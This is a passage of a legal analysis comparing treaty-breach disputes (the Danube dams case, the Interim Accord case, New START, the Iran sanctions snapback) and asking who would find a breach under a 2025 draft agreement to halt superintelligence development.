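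The last justification was that the diversion was a countermeasure. Czechoslovakia met two of the conditions, since Hungary had broken the treaty first and Czechoslovakia had often asked it to comply. But the diversion was disproportionate, because Czechoslovakia had taken control of a shared river and deprived Hungary of its right to an equitable and reasonable share of the water, which Hungary had not lost by breaking the treaty.

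The Court cited the Air Services award on countermeasures but judged proportionality differently. The 1978 arbitrators had roughly compared the two airlines' losses and the principles at stake. In 1997 the Court acknowledged that Czechoslovakia had made vast investments and that leaving the system idle would have been very costly, but it never compared those losses with Hungary's. It relied on the kind of right that Czechoslovakia had overridden and on the scale of the diversion. The result is convincing when a state takes at least four-fifths of a border river, but the Court did not say how much water Czechoslovakia could lawfully have taken. It also left open whether the diversion was reversible, as a countermeasure should be.

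### Hungary ends the treaty

On 19 May 1992, before the diversion, Hungary notified Czechoslovakia that it was terminating the treaty with effect from 25 May. Its immediate reason was that Czechoslovakia had refused to suspend work on Variant C while the European Commission tried to mediate.

The dispute now involved two bodies of law. The law of treaties determines whether a treaty is still in force, while the law of state responsibility determines whether a state is responsible for breaking it. Fitzmaurice (2022) likens the mix of these questions, environmental law and river law to a Gordian knot. The Court kept the two bodies of law separate, so an excuse for not performing the treaty was not a ground for ending it.

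The treaty had no termination clause, so Hungary needed a ground in general law. For the reason just given, the Court rejected necessity. It also rejected Hungary's claim that performance had become impossible, partly because Hungary had caused the problem by failing to build. The end of communism did not qualify as a fundamental change of circumstances, since the treaty was about electricity, floods and shipping. New environmental standards did not end the treaty either, because the parties could take them into account under its existing articles.

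Hungary's other ground was material breach. Article 60 of the Vienna Convention defines this as a repudiation of the treaty that the Convention does not allow, or a violation of a provision essential to the treaty's object or purpose. If one party to a treaty between two states commits a material breach, the other can invoke the breach as a ground for terminating or suspending the treaty.

When one party breaches a treaty with many parties, the others can suspend or end the treaty if they all agree. A party specially affected by the breach can suspend the treaty between itself and the offender. If each party's performance depends on everyone else's, and the breach radically changes every party's position, any party except the offender may suspend its own obligations, even towards parties that have complied.

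Disarmament is the standard example, because a state that has given up a weapon is in danger if one of the others secretly keeps it. A halt obligation for AI training would probably work the same way. But under this rule a single party can only suspend the treaty, and ending it requires the agreement of all the others. The drafters can replace these rules, because the treaty's own provisions on breach take precedence over Article 60.

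Hungary's notice of termination failed mainly because the Court found it premature. Czechoslovakia did not break the treaty until it diverted the river in October 1992, five months after the notice. No breach had therefore injured Hungary either when it gave notice or when the termination was supposed to take effect.

The ruling was strict, since the dam was under construction and Czechoslovakia had refused to stop. But the Czechoslovak prime minister had written in April that there was still time to reach agreement before the river was dammed, and the Court took that possibility seriously. If a state could end a treaty over a breach it only expected, it could end one over a breach that might never happen.

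A later notice would not have helped Hungary either. The Court held that Hungary had damaged its own right to terminate, because its earlier breach had led Czechoslovakia to put Variant C into operation. The Court also refused to treat the treaty as ended merely because both sides had broken it, reasoning that this would have "disturbing implications" for treaties generally. The judges found by eleven votes to four that the treaty remained in force.

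### The procedure for leaving a treaty

Hungary had given six days' notice. The United Nations' *Vienna Convention on the Law of Treaties* (1969) sets out a much slower procedure in Articles 65 to 67:

1. A party that wants to suspend or end a treaty notifies the others in writing, stating what it proposes to do and why.
2. The others normally have at least three months to object, although the period can be shorter in cases of special urgency.
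3. If nobody objects, the party may go ahead. To end the treaty, it must send the others a formal written instrument.
4. If another party objects, they must look for a peaceful settlement, for example by negotiation or arbitration. If they have found none after twelve months, any of them can usually start conciliation, which ends in a report that does not bind them.

The Convention did not apply directly to the 1977 treaty, because both countries joined the Convention after concluding that treaty. But they agreed that these articles at least generally reflected customary law. The Court quoted its earlier opinion that the proper length of notice varies from case to case, and that the parties should work it out in good faith. It did not hold that custom imposes a fixed three-month period.

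The procedure gives the other side time to deny a breach or correct it. It rarely leads to a binding decision, because under Article 66 a party can go to the Court without the other side's further consent only if the dispute is about the most fundamental rules of international law.

### Greece and the Interim Accord

Greece made similar arguments in the International Court of Justice's *Application of the Interim Accord of 13 September 1995* (2011), and also lost. The case concerned the country that is now North Macedonia. Greece objected to its original name, the Republic of Macedonia, and the UN had admitted it in 1993 under a provisional one, "the former Yugoslav Republic of Macedonia". In the 1995 accord, Greece promised not to object if its neighbour applied to join an international organisation, unless that organisation was going to use a name other than the provisional one.

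At the NATO summit in Bucharest in April 2008, Greece opposed its neighbour's admission. The neighbour sued that November under a clause in the accord that gave the Court jurisdiction. Greece argued that its neighbour meant to keep calling itself the Republic of Macedonia inside NATO. The Court held that the accord did not restrict what the country called itself, so Greece had broken its promise.

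Greece also claimed that a state may withhold its own performance when the other party fails to perform, that Greece was responding to a material breach, and that its objection was a countermeasure, though it had initially denied relying on one. All three defences required an earlier breach by the other side and a connection between that breach and the objection.

The International Court of Justice found only one of the breaches Greece alleged, the display of a prohibited symbol in 2004. The breach was not material, and it ended that year, so a countermeasure in 2008 could not have been aimed at stopping it. Greece also failed to show that it had objected in response to the symbol. Roucounas (2011), the judge Greece had chosen for the case, dissented in *Application of Interim Accord*.

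The judgment makes it harder for a state to break a promise first and look for a justification later. A government that believes another has broken a halt agreement would do well to record the accusation and communicate it before responding. Otherwise, years later, it may be unable to show that the alleged breach was its reason for acting.

### The right to act first and the duty to be correct

A state may act first in the limited sense that the Court did not condemn Hungary, Czechoslovakia or Greece merely for acting without asking a court for permission. The Court declined to decide whether Hungary should first have used the dispute procedure in the 1977 treaty.

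But a state that acts before a court has ruled takes the risk of being wrong. The Court judged Hungary's suspension by what Hungary could prove about conditions in 1989, and Hungary had been in breach since then, not just since the judgment. If it had met all the conditions of necessity, its conduct would have been excusable from the start.

A state can also respond unlawfully to a breach it has correctly identified. Czechoslovakia had correctly accused Hungary of breaking the treaty, but it committed its own breach by taking too much water in response. The International Law Commission's rule that a state takes countermeasures at its own risk therefore covers both the risk that the accusation is mistaken and the risk that a court will find the response excessive.

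### Eight years from suspension to judgment

Hungary tried to sue on 23 October 1992, the day Czechoslovakia began closing the riverbed. Hungary admitted that the Court had no basis for jurisdiction, and Czechoslovakia did not respond to the application. Five days later, with the European Commission mediating, the two governments agreed in principle to go to the Court. Hungary and Slovakia signed a special agreement in April 1993, and the judgment followed in September 1997, more than eight years after Hungary first stopped work.

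The special agreement barred both sides from asking the Court for interim protection. They promised to arrange a temporary sharing of the water themselves but did not do so until April 1995, and the diversion continued in the meantime without any agreed flow for the old riverbed. They then set that flow at an annual average of 400 cubic metres per second, compared with a basic flow of 50 in the original plan. A prohibited AI training run could finish within a few months, long before judges could hear a case on this timetable.

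By 1997 the power station at Gabčíkovo had been running for almost five years. The International Court of Justice acknowledged that a ruling that would have been correct in 1989 or 1992 "could be a miscarriage of justice" by then. It did not order Slovakia to demolish the dam at Čunovo. Nor did it order Hungary to build the dam at Nagymaros, which no longer had a purpose because both countries had given up peak mode. Unless they agreed otherwise, the two countries had to operate Čunovo jointly and compensate each other, though the Court suggested that they could cancel their claims.

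The Court said that facts created by unlawful conduct do not determine the law, and it held that the treaty was still in force. In practice, however, Slovakia kept its dam, although Czechoslovakia had had no right to operate it alone, and Hungary did not have to build the one it had unlawfully abandoned. The Court left the remaining details to negotiation, but the two governments failed to agree on how to carry out the judgment, and in September 1998 Slovakia asked the Court for an additional one.

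## Arms control without a judge: New START and the Iran sanctions snapback

Hungary and Slovakia eventually took their dispute to court. The United States and Russia never did so over New START, the last treaty limiting their long-range nuclear weapons, and no court has ruled on whether UN sanctions on Iran are in force. The United States and Russia each acted on their own reading of New START. For Iran, the UN Security Council had agreed in advance that one state's belief in a breach would have legal effect.

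### Limits and inspections under New START

New START took effect in February 2011. Its central limits for each side were 1,550 deployed nuclear warheads, 700 deployed missiles and heavy bombers, and 800 launchers and bombers in total, deployed or not.

Most of the other rules helped each side check that the other was complying. *The United States Accuses Russia of Not Complying with New START Treaty* (2023), a note in the *American Journal of International Law*, lists them. Each side could carry out eighteen on-site inspections a year. The two governments exchanged databases twice a year and notified each other when weapons moved. They also shared some telemetry, the data a missile transmits in flight. By February 2023 they had conducted 328 inspections and exchanged 25,449 notifications.

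New START did not provide for a court or arbitrator. Disputes about compliance went to the Bilateral Consultative Commission, where the two governments met at least twice a year and could settle only what they both agreed on. Each state could judge for itself whether extraordinary events had jeopardised its supreme interests and, if so, withdraw on three months' notice. The treaty had no similar clause for suspension.

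### The American finding of January 2023

The two governments paused inspections in March 2020 because of the pandemic. The United States ended the pause in June 2022 and announced an inspection on 8 August. Russia responded by exempting all its facilities, citing a treaty provision on temporary exemptions. It complained that American visa and travel restrictions prevented its inspectors from reaching the United States. In November it called off a Commission meeting four days before it was due to start, blaming Washington for poor relations.

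In January 2023 the US State Department reported to Congress that Russia had broken its obligations to allow inspections and to convene the Commission on time. The department argued that the exemption provision was meant for specific conditions at specific facilities. This is the more plausible reading, since a state that could exempt every facility for as long as it liked would have no real duty to admit inspectors.

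The State Department was more cautious about the number of Russian warheads. According to the Arms Control Association's *Russia Suspends New START*, the department recorded a concern rather than a violation over the 1,550-warhead limit, and thought Russia had probably remained below the limit at the end of 2022. Russia's last declaration, for September 2022, listed 1,549.

The Russian Foreign Ministry "categorically" rejected the American allegations in its *Foreign Ministry statement regarding the Treaty on Measures for the Further Reduction*, published on 8 February 2023. The only body set up to discuss such disagreements was not meeting.

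### Russia suspends the treaty

On 21 February 2023 President Vladimir Putin announced that Russia was suspending its participation in New START but not withdrawing. The Russian Foreign Ministry gave two main legal grounds. It accused the United States of a material breach, alleging that Washington had exceeded the treaty's numerical limits and obstructed verification. It also claimed a fundamental change of circumstances, arguing that Washington was seeking Russia's "strategic defeat", contrary to the principles in the treaty's preamble.

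Russia promised to observe the numerical limits until the treaty expired and to keep announcing missile launches under a separate 1988 agreement. It said the suspension could be reversed if the United States showed political will and worked towards a general de-escalation, according to Interfax's *Decision to suspend New START could be reversible*. The Federation of American Scientists' *The Aftermath* describes more specific conditions: an end to American support for Ukraine, and arms control talks that included France and the United Kingdom.

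The United States replied in a diplomatic note of 14 March that the suspension was legally invalid and that Russia remained bound. It also published a rebuttal of each alleged American violation and insisted that Russian inspectors had been free to come.

Russia's argument about changed circumstances was weak. In the Danube case, even the collapse of communism had not been enough to end a treaty on that ground. New START limited nuclear weapons, and states usually negotiate such limits with countries they distrust. If hostility were enough to justify suspending an arms control treaty, states could suspend it when it was most needed.

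The claim of material breach had more substance. Russia had long complained that the United States had converted some submarine launch tubes and B-52 bombers to non-nuclear use in ways Russia could not verify, and then stopped counting them. In March 2023 the American total of launchers and bombers was 800, the treaty's maximum, so if one of the excluded items should have counted, the United States was over the limit. The Federation of American Scientists notes that the United States could reopen the four converted tubes on each submarine, though this would probably take months or years. The Russian worry was therefore not absurd, but deciding whether the conversions met the treaty's requirements would have taken technical experts.

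Russia also left the United States no time to answer the accusation. It gave formal notice on 28 February and stopped sending data and notifications the same day. The Vienna Convention's three months' notice did not strictly bind Russia, because the United States has never ratified the Convention.

Russia could have withdrawn lawfully on its own judgment by giving three months' notice, but that would also have freed the United States from the numerical limits. Russia instead suspended the treaty and promised to observe the limits, which allowed it to stop inspections while giving the United States a reason to observe them too.

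### What each side withheld

The U.S. State Department's *U.S. Countermeasures in Response to Russia's Violations of the New START Treaty* (2023), a fact sheet of 1 June, describes four measures the United States took in response. The United States first withheld the database due on 30 March, after confirming that Russia would not send its own. The other three measures began on 1 June.

| Subject | Russia | United States |
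|---|---|---|
| Databases due every March and September | Sent none after suspending | Withheld its own from 30 March 2023, but published overall totals in May |
| Notifications about the status and location of weapons | Stopped on 28 February 2023 | Stopped on 1 June 2023 |
| Inspections | Refused them from August 2022 | Revoked inspectors' visas and the clearances for their aircraft |
| Telemetry | Refused to meet to agree on an exchange | Provided none |
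| Central limits | Promised to observe them | Continued to observe them |
| Launch notices under the 1988 agreement | Promised to continue them | Continued them |

The United States called all four measures lawful countermeasures, but it hardly needed that justification for withholding telemetry. The two sides owed each other telemetry only for an agreed number of launches, and they had not agreed on a number. The State Department itself pointed out that the treaty did not require the United States to provide telemetry unilaterally. Withholding it was therefore closer to retorsion.

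### Reciprocity and reversibility

The United States reciprocated by withholding the same kinds of information and access as Russia, so the two countries' measures were easier to compare than the air routes in the Air Services case. It also acted after Russia each time. Ending Russian inspections in the United States had little effect on Russia, because it had not announced one since February 2020.

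Most of the measures were also reversible. American officials could issue new visas and clearances, resume notifications or send a database late. The State Department said it had told Russia about the measures in advance and offered to reverse them if Russia returned to compliance. But neither side could recover the inspections it had missed, because an inspector who visits a missile base in 2025 cannot find out how many warheads a missile carried in 2023.

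The choice of what to withhold mattered at least as much. The United States withheld information but kept its forces within the treaty's limits. Deploying warheads above the limit would have been harder to undo and would have damaged the treaty's main purpose. Similarly, a government that suspected a rival of breaking an obligation to halt AI training could stop sharing its own reports while keeping its own training halted.

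American officials said the measures were meant to induce Russia to return to compliance, the only purpose that the International Law Commission accepts for a countermeasure. But Jake Sullivan, the national security adviser, also said the measures would ensure that Russia did not "receive benefits from a treaty they refuse to abide by", which sounds more like restoring a balance. A tribunal would probably have tolerated the mixed motives, since the measures were mild and the United States offered to end them.

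They did not change Russia's behaviour. An American official said on 2 June 2023 that Moscow had "refused to change their current course", according to Arms Control Today's *Russia to Consider U.S. Arms Control Proposal*. Russia did not resume inspections or data exchanges before the treaty expired.

The American measures were probably lawful whether or not Russia's suspension was valid. If it was invalid, Russia was breaking the treaty and the United States could take countermeasures. If it was valid, it released both parties from the suspended duties, including the American duty to provide the data that the United States withheld. The legal disagreement therefore mattered more for the central limits, which the United States considered binding on Russia and Russia said it was observing voluntarily. It made no difference to Russia's conduct as long as Russia stayed within those limits.

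### A warhead limit that was hard to verify

In its *Report to Congress on Implementation of the New START Treaty* (2025), the U.S. State Department could not determine that Russia had kept to the limit of 1,550 warheads throughout 2024. The department had high confidence that Russia had not gone far over the limit, but thought that Russia "may have exceeded" it by a small number for parts of the year.

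Inspectors used to choose one missile at a base and count its warheads. They could do this up to ten times a year, and the risk of being caught discouraged false declarations. Without inspections or Russian data, the United States relied on what the treaty called national technical means, such as satellites. The State Department conceded that inspections and data would not have removed all uncertainty about the exact number of warheads. Russia reaffirmed in December 2024 that it meant to respect the limits but declined to discuss the American concerns.

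The report is a good example of auto-interpretation. The State Department openly assumed that Russia's suspension was invalid, "consistent with the United States' established conclusion", and most of its findings of non-compliance followed from that assumption. A reader who accepted the Russian position would reject those findings without disputing any facts. The doubt about the warheads, however, was factual, and nobody outside Russia had enough information to resolve it.

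The United States could tolerate this doubt because it concluded that Russia's violations did not threaten American national security, and it kept observing the limits itself. A few extra warheads make little difference when both arsenals are that large. An AI system slightly above a capability trigger might matter much more, and a government that suspected its rival of training one might be less willing to wait.

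### The treaty expires

New START expired on 5 February 2026. In September 2025 Putin had offered to observe the central limits for another year if the United States did the same. President Donald Trump said the offer sounded like a good idea, but Liang (2026) reports in *New START Expires As U.S. Urges ‘Modernized’ Treaty* that Washington never formally responded.

After three years of disagreement over whether Russia could suspend New START, the two governments agreed that it had ended. According to the Russian Foreign Ministry's *Statement of the Ministry of Foreign Affairs of Russia Concerning the Expiration* (2026), the parties no longer had any obligations under the treaty and were "in principle free to choose their next steps". The statement also defended the 2023 suspension and maintained that American conduct had amounted to a material breach.

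In *Note verbale dated 6 February 2026 from the United States Delegation*, the American under secretary of state Thomas DiNanno (2026) told the Conference on Disarmament in Geneva that New START's central limits had expired and that the treaty allowed no further extension. He added that extending it would have been a mistake anyway, because it did not cover China's growing arsenal or Russia's shorter-range nuclear weapons. In his view, the treaty's expiry ended "U.S. unilateral restraint".

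The Lotus principle describes this situation, although some obligations remain. The Non-Proliferation Treaty still requires both countries to negotiate on disarmament in good faith, and DiNanno acknowledged that the United States has an obligation under the treaty. That duty does not specify a number of warheads, so either country can expand its arsenal while claiming to be willing to talk.

The Russian foreign minister, Sergey Lavrov, told parliament on 11 February that Russia would keep to the old limits as long as the United States did. This policy depends on Russia's own estimate of American forces, since the two sides no longer exchange the data that would confirm it.

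Formal negotiations had not begun by late November 2026. As The Korea Times reported in *Trump, Xi and Putin release 'peace declaration' from unprecedented summit* (2026), the leaders of the United States, China and Russia met in Shenzhen on 19 November and promised a dialogue on nuclear risks, but gave no date and announced no talks on reducing weapons. The next day the Russian deputy foreign minister, Sergey Ryabkov, said there were no grounds to expect a formal nuclear arms control dialogue with the United States, with or without China, according to Kommersant's *Рябков* (2026).

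### How the Iran snapback works

Under New START, each side's belief that the other had broken the treaty had no automatic consequences. Security Council Resolution 2231 on Iran gave such a belief much greater legal effect.

In July 2015 Iran accepted limits on its nuclear programme under the Joint Comprehensive Plan of Action (JCPOA), an agreement with China, France, Germany, Russia, the United Kingdom, the United States and the European Union. In return, UN Security Council Resolution 2231 ended the sanctions that the Council had imposed on Iran since 2006, although some restrictions on arms and missiles continued for several years.

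The Western governments wanted to be able to restore the sanctions if Iran broke its promises. Normally, China or Russia could have vetoed this, because each of the Council's five permanent members can block a resolution. Paragraphs 11 and 12 of Resolution 2231 avoid the problem with a procedure known as the snapback:

1. A state participating in the JCPOA notifies the Council of an issue that it "believes" to be significant non-performance of the agreement.
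2. The Council has 30 days to vote on a resolution that would keep the sanctions lifted. If no member proposes one within ten days, the Council's president must do so.
3. Unless the Council adopts that resolution or decides otherwise, the old sanctions apply again after the thirtieth day.

The veto therefore has the opposite of its usual effect. The sanctions return unless the Council adopts a resolution to stop them, and any permanent member that wants them back can veto that resolution.

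The procedure resembles a self-judging clause because the notifying state does not have to prove the breach to anyone. But only a JCPOA participant can start it, and the word "believes" does not apply to that condition. The WTO panel had similarly limited "which it considers".

Unless the sanctions returned first, all the resolution's provisions would end on 18 October 2025, and the Council would stop considering the Iranian nuclear issue.

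### The American attempt of 2020

Trump took the United States out of the JCPOA in May 2018. On 14 August 2020 the Council voted on an American resolution to extend a UN arms embargo on Iran that was about to expire. Only two members supported it, two opposed it and eleven abstained. Six days later the United States notified the Council that Iran was in significant non-performance and claimed that the 30 days had begun.

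Iran had openly exceeded several limits on uranium by then, so the dispute was mainly about whether the United States was still a participant. The United States relied on paragraph 10 of Resolution 2231, which lists it among the "JCPOA participants". The Council had never amended the list, and the resolution had no provision removing that status from a state that left the agreement.

France, Germany and the United Kingdom shared many of the American concerns about Iran, but they replied that the United States had stopped being a participant in 2018. Theirs was the better view. The list identified the states that had made the agreement, and the United States had announced that it was ending its participation. A state that had stopped performing its part of the agreement could hardly still claim the special power given to those who carried it out. But the American argument was not frivolous,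 since the drafters could easily have added a sentence about states that leave and did not.

Thirteen of the Council's fifteen members disputed the notice. The Council's president declined to take further action, citing the lack of agreement, so the Council never held the vote described in paragraph 11. In September the United States declared that the sanctions had returned. The UN Secretary-General did not act on the declaration because of the uncertainty, and most governments ignored it. The Biden administration withdrew the claim in February 2021.

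### The European notice of 2025

France, Germany and the United Kingdom sent their own notice on 28 August 2025. They had never left the JCPOA, so the objection that had defeated the United States did not apply to them. By then Iran held a large stockpile of uranium enriched to 60 per cent, although the JCPOA had limited enrichment to 3.67 per cent. The three governments had offered to delay the snapback if Iran resumed negotiations, readmitted inspectors and accounted for its uranium, but the two sides did not agree.

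This time the Council followed the procedure. On 19 September it voted on a resolution to keep the sanctions lifted. Algeria, China, Pakistan and Russia voted in favour, nine members voted against, and Guyana and South Korea abstained. A resolution needs nine votes in favour, so this one would have failed even without a veto. On 26 September a Chinese and Russian proposal to extend Resolution 2231 by six months received the same four votes, with nine against and two abstentions.

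The sanctions returned the next evening in New York. They include asset freezes and restrictions on arms and ballistic missiles, according to India TV's *Russia, China veto US-backed UN bid to extend monitoring of Iran* (2026). In 30 days, three governments had restored measures that they could not have persuaded Russia and China to adopt in an ordinary vote.

### Iran's objections

Iran, Russia and China called the notice void. They argued that the three European governments had not properly used the JCPOA's own dispute procedure before going to the Council. They also argued that the Europeans could not punish Iran for failing to perform the agreement because they had broken it themselves, by failing to provide the economic benefits promised to Iran and by keeping some sanctions that were due to end in 2023.

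The Europeans replied that they had started the dispute procedure in January 2020. The text of Resolution 2231 also supports their position. It "encourages" participants to settle problems through the JCPOA's procedures, but paragraph 11 requires only a notification from a participant and does not mention any earlier steps.

The accusation about Europe's own conduct is more serious. In the Danube case, Hungary had damaged its right to end the treaty by breaking it first. But Hungary was invoking the general law of treaties, while the European governments were using a power that the Security Council had given to every participant without requiring perfect performance. Any European failures also fell short of leaving the agreement, as the United States had done. The European notice was probably valid, though a court might have wanted to examine the history of the dispute procedure more closely.

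Resolution 2231 allowed a very fast response to a suspected breach, especially compared with the Danube case. But it did not prevent disagreement about whether a state had used the procedure properly. In 2020 governments disputed whether the United States could invoke it. In 2025 they disputed whether three states that were undoubtedly participants had lost the right to invoke it or had skipped a necessary step. The notifying state's belief settled neither dispute, and the Council had not given anyone else the authority to settle them.

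Russia and China could not stop the sanctions from returning, but they could refuse to recognise their return. If the European notice was void, the sanctions never came back and the resolution expired as planned on 18 October 2025. If the notice was valid, the sanctions had returned three weeks earlier and the planned expiry no longer mattered.

### The sanctions in late 2026

The Security Council committee responsible for the restored sanctions had not met in the year since its revival, according to Arab News' *UN sanctions committee paralyzed as nuclear watchdog refers Iran to Security Council*. Russia and China rejected its legitimacy and blocked its work. The Council could not agree on a chair, and diplomats said the two countries had rejected all eight experts whom UN officials proposed in April 2026 to monitor the sanctions.

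On 17 September 2026 the United States asked the Council to extend the mandate of the expert panel for a year. Eleven members voted in favour and Pakistan and Somalia abstained, but Russia and China vetoed the proposal. The snapback had removed the veto only from the decision to restore the sanctions. Monitoring them required new decisions, which could still be vetoed.

The two sides had not changed their legal positions either. Mehr News Agency's *Russia, China veto US resolution about Iran sanctions* reports the Russian ambassador as saying that the snapback had never taken place and the committee was illegitimate. The National's *Russia and China veto US draft to extend UN monitoring of Iran* (2026) quotes the British ambassador as telling the Council that the sanctions remained "fully in force, binding on each and every UN member state". She also said that the veto did not affect them.

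The facts about Iran's nuclear programme were also becoming harder to establish. The International Atomic Energy Agency, the UN-linked body that inspects nuclear sites, remained the main independent source, but the United States told the Security Council that Iran had denied the agency access and had not reported on the status of its declared nuclear material. On 9 September the agency's board voted 23 to 3, with China, Niger and Russia opposed, to refer Iran to the Council for breaking its inspection obligations. The referral was the first in twenty years, and the Council's members could not agree on whether the Iranian nuclear issue was still on their agenda.

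Governments and companies meanwhile have to choose which reading to follow. Under the British reading, a country that sells Iran ballistic missile parts violates a binding Council decision, while under the Russian reading the UN sanctions that would forbid the sale no longer exist.

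## Who finds a breach in the 2025 draft agreement to halt superintelligence

When governments disputed the snapback notices on Iran, nobody had the authority to decide who was right. The drafters of a halt obligation for AI could try to avoid this problem by naming a body to decide such disputes. The fullest published text of such an agreement is *An International Agreement to Prevent the Premature Creation of Artificial Superintelligence* (Scher, Abecassis and colleagues, 2025). Its four authors work at the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), which wants governments to stop the development of superintelligent AI.

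The draft agreement is a research proposal, and no state has adopted it. MIRI's *A Draft of a Treaty, with Annotations* explains that members of the US Congress, among others, had asked for concrete proposals. The authors conceded in November 2025 that governments lacked the political will for the agreement. Scher, Abecassis and colleagues (2026) repeated this when the paper appeared under the same title in conference proceedings that July.

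The draft is still a good test of the exception in paragraph 81 of the Air Services award, which covers questions that states have agreed to leave to someone else. The draft would create an international organisation with inspectors, a technical staff and a governing council. The question is whether any of these bodies could tell the United States or China that it had broken the agreement.

### A limit that officials can count

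The draft prohibits the development of artificial superintelligence, defined as an AI that "could plan and successfully execute the destruction of humanity". This definition would be useless as a threshold, because no government would want to test whether a system met it. The main limits are therefore on the amount of computation used in training, measured in FLOPs. One FLOP is a single arithmetic operation on a computer.

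1. No party may train a new system with more than 10²⁴ FLOP.
2. Between 10²² and 10²⁴ FLOP, a party needs approval before it starts, and training takes place under monitoring.
3. Below 10²² FLOP, a party may train without asking anyone.
4. A party may give a system that existed before the agreement no more than 10²³ FLOP of further training in one run.

Scher and colleagues illustrate the limits with Nvidia's H100, a specialised AI chip. Sixteen of them cost about $500,000 in 2025 and would take about a week to perform 10²² operations, or two years to perform 10²⁴. By mid-2025 developers had trained between 50 and 100 models with more computation than the upper limit. Scher and colleagues set it low to leave a margin of safety, because better algorithms keep reducing the computation that a given ability requires, by about a factor of three each year.

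The drafters would have preferred to limit capabilities directly, but before a new system is trained, "no one has the technical ability to confidently predict" what it will be able to do. Finke (2026), in *International Agreements to Limit Frontier AI*, adds that nobody has yet defined levels of capability in a way that would withstand deliberate evasion, and that states may disagree about which capabilities are too valuable to restrict.

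A numerical threshold leaves less room for auto-interpretation than a capability trigger. Two honest governments can study the same AI system and disagree about whether it is "dangerous". If the limit is a number, they will mostly disagree about facts, which a reliable record of what the chips did could settle. Scher and colleagues cite the 1974 Threshold Test Ban Treaty, which capped American and Soviet underground nuclear tests at 150 kilotons. They argue that numerical caps prevent disputes over "differing interpretations of qualitative language".

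Reliable records may be hard to obtain, however. *Mechanisms to Verify International Agreements About AI Development* (Scher and Thiergart, 2024) concludes that it would be difficult to verify that data centres are not carrying out a large training run. A state could spread the work over many small sites. Inspectors could check the declared work by repeating a sample of it, but they would need computers that both sides trusted, which the paper calls "a tall order". Lawyers could also argue about the count, since the draft's definition of a training run leaves open whether several shorter runs on the same system add up to one.

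The draft also contains capability triggers. Its technical body can pause an approved training run if monitoring reveals "worrisome AI capabilities or behaviors". Another article restricts research that "would materially advance toward ASI" (artificial superintelligence). Applying either phrase requires judgment, and a government with a promising research programme will probably read them more narrowly than its rival would.

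Under one definition, a party that exceeds the training limits without authorisation is assumed to be trying to create superintelligence. This makes accusations easier to prove, because the accuser has to establish how much computation the party used but not why. The assumption is important for the draft's provisions on the use of force.

### Permission to train

The organisation would have two main parts. The Executive Council would set policy and approve special inspections, and its first members would be the United States and China. The Coalition Technical Body would coordinate monitoring and propose technical rules, under a Director-General whom the Council appoints.

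Within 120 days of the agreement taking effect, each party would have to place every group of chips more powerful than sixteen H100s in a declared facility. A party planning a training run in the monitored range would submit its code, its data and an estimate of the computation. American and Chinese inspectors at the site would both have to approve the run in writing.

In this range, disagreement means nobody trains. This reverses the starting point of the Lotus judgment. A state that joined the agreement would need permission from two governments, one of which might be its main rival.

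Under Article VII, doubt also counts against the user of the chips. If the technical body concludes that existing methods cannot give enough assurance about what some chips are doing, their owner must switch them off, and inspectors must keep checking that they stay off. In the Danube case, by contrast, Hungary had to prove a danger before it could stop work on the dams.

Each member of the Executive Council can veto the technical body's decisions, which weakens the rule on switching off chips. Scher and colleagues note that even the body's rapid decisions "must survive being vetoed by any Executive Council member". If the body decided that verification at an American data centre was inadequate, the United States could apparently veto the decision. The Director-General can tighten the computation limits immediately in an emergency, but the change lapses after thirty days unless the Council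 approves it. To refuse a training run, however, an inspector only has to withhold a signature.

### Inspections and the first five days

Suspicion of a breach would usually begin with a government's own intelligence. The United States and China would each run an independent verification effort, and the technical body would have to give both of them everything it received, unfiltered. They would therefore share far more information than the United States and Russia did after 2023. They could still draw different conclusions from it, and the draft does not require them to reconcile their findings. According to the draft, both governments would probably insist on doing their own analysis.

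Any party could request a challenge inspection of a suspicious site. If the Executive Council approved, the host country would have to admit inspectors within 24 hours. But the Council approves inspections by consensus, so the United States and China could each block an inspection of its own territory. The inspected state must also accept the inspectors. A state might not refuse, because refusing would look suspicious, but if it did, the other side would not get the evidence it wanted.

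Article XI sets out what happens when one party suspects another:

1. The concerned party notifies the other party and shares its concern with the Director-General and the Council.
2. The other party acknowledges the notice within 36 hours and gives an explanation within five days.
3. If this does not resolve the matter, the concerned party can ask the Council to help adjudicate. The Council can have the technical body gather documents, hold closed technical sessions and recommend a solution.
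4. If the Council finds a violation, it can require more monitoring or the surrender of AI hardware, call for sanctions, or recommend what the draft calls protective actions.

The Chemical Weapons Convention, the model for much of this article, allows ten days for an explanation. Scher and colleagues chose five days because AI develops quickly, and thought even that might be too long. The Council has no deadline for its own decision. The draft also does not send disputes to a court or arbitrator, although the Convention encourages parties to refer cases to the International Court of Justice where appropriate.

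Whether five days is fast enough depends on the number of chips. On the draft's assumptions about sixteen H100s, a hidden group of 1,000 would take about twelve days to reach the limit of 10²⁴ FLOP, while 100,000 would take less than three hours. The deadline could help stop a small secret project partway through. A large data centre would cross the limit long before the first acknowledgement was due, so the agreement would have to rely on inspectors already at the site.

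### A council of two

Article III provides that "all proactive Executive Council decisions require consensus among members", and that the Council does not adopt proposed changes without consensus. No clause excludes a member from voting in its own case. If China accused the United States of a prohibited training run, the United States could block the finding, and China could likewise block a finding against itself.

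The Council has two members, so even a simple majority needs both votes. Unless the Council grew, it would make no difference whether a finding of violation counts as a "proactive" decision, a word the draft does not define. The reference to "proposed changes" gives some support to the view that it does not, since a finding about past conduct changes nothing by itself, but the article contains no other voting rule for such findings.

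Excluding the accused state from the vote would not solve the problem either. On a two-member council, the accuser would then decide alone, and its reading of the agreement would become the official one. No voting rule can make a council of two rivals a neutral third party in a dispute between them.

| Decision | Who takes it | If the United States and China disagree |
|---|---|---|
| Approving training between 10²² and 10²⁴ FLOP | American and Chinese inspectors | The training does not start |
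| Switching off chips that inspectors cannot verify | Technical body | Either can veto the decision |
| Holding a challenge inspection | Executive Council | No inspection takes place |
| Finding a violation | Executive Council | There is no finding |
| Taking protective action | Any single party | The action can go ahead |
| Finding that a protective action was improper | Executive Council | There is no finding |

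Other states would have no veto. If the United States and China agreed that Brazil had broken the agreement, they could make a finding against it and order it to give up hardware. Because Brazil would have accepted this procedure by joining, the finding would be authoritative in Leo Gross's sense. The two Council members could even amend the agreement for everyone. In effect, the exception in paragraph 81 would apply to every party except the two most important, the United States and China.

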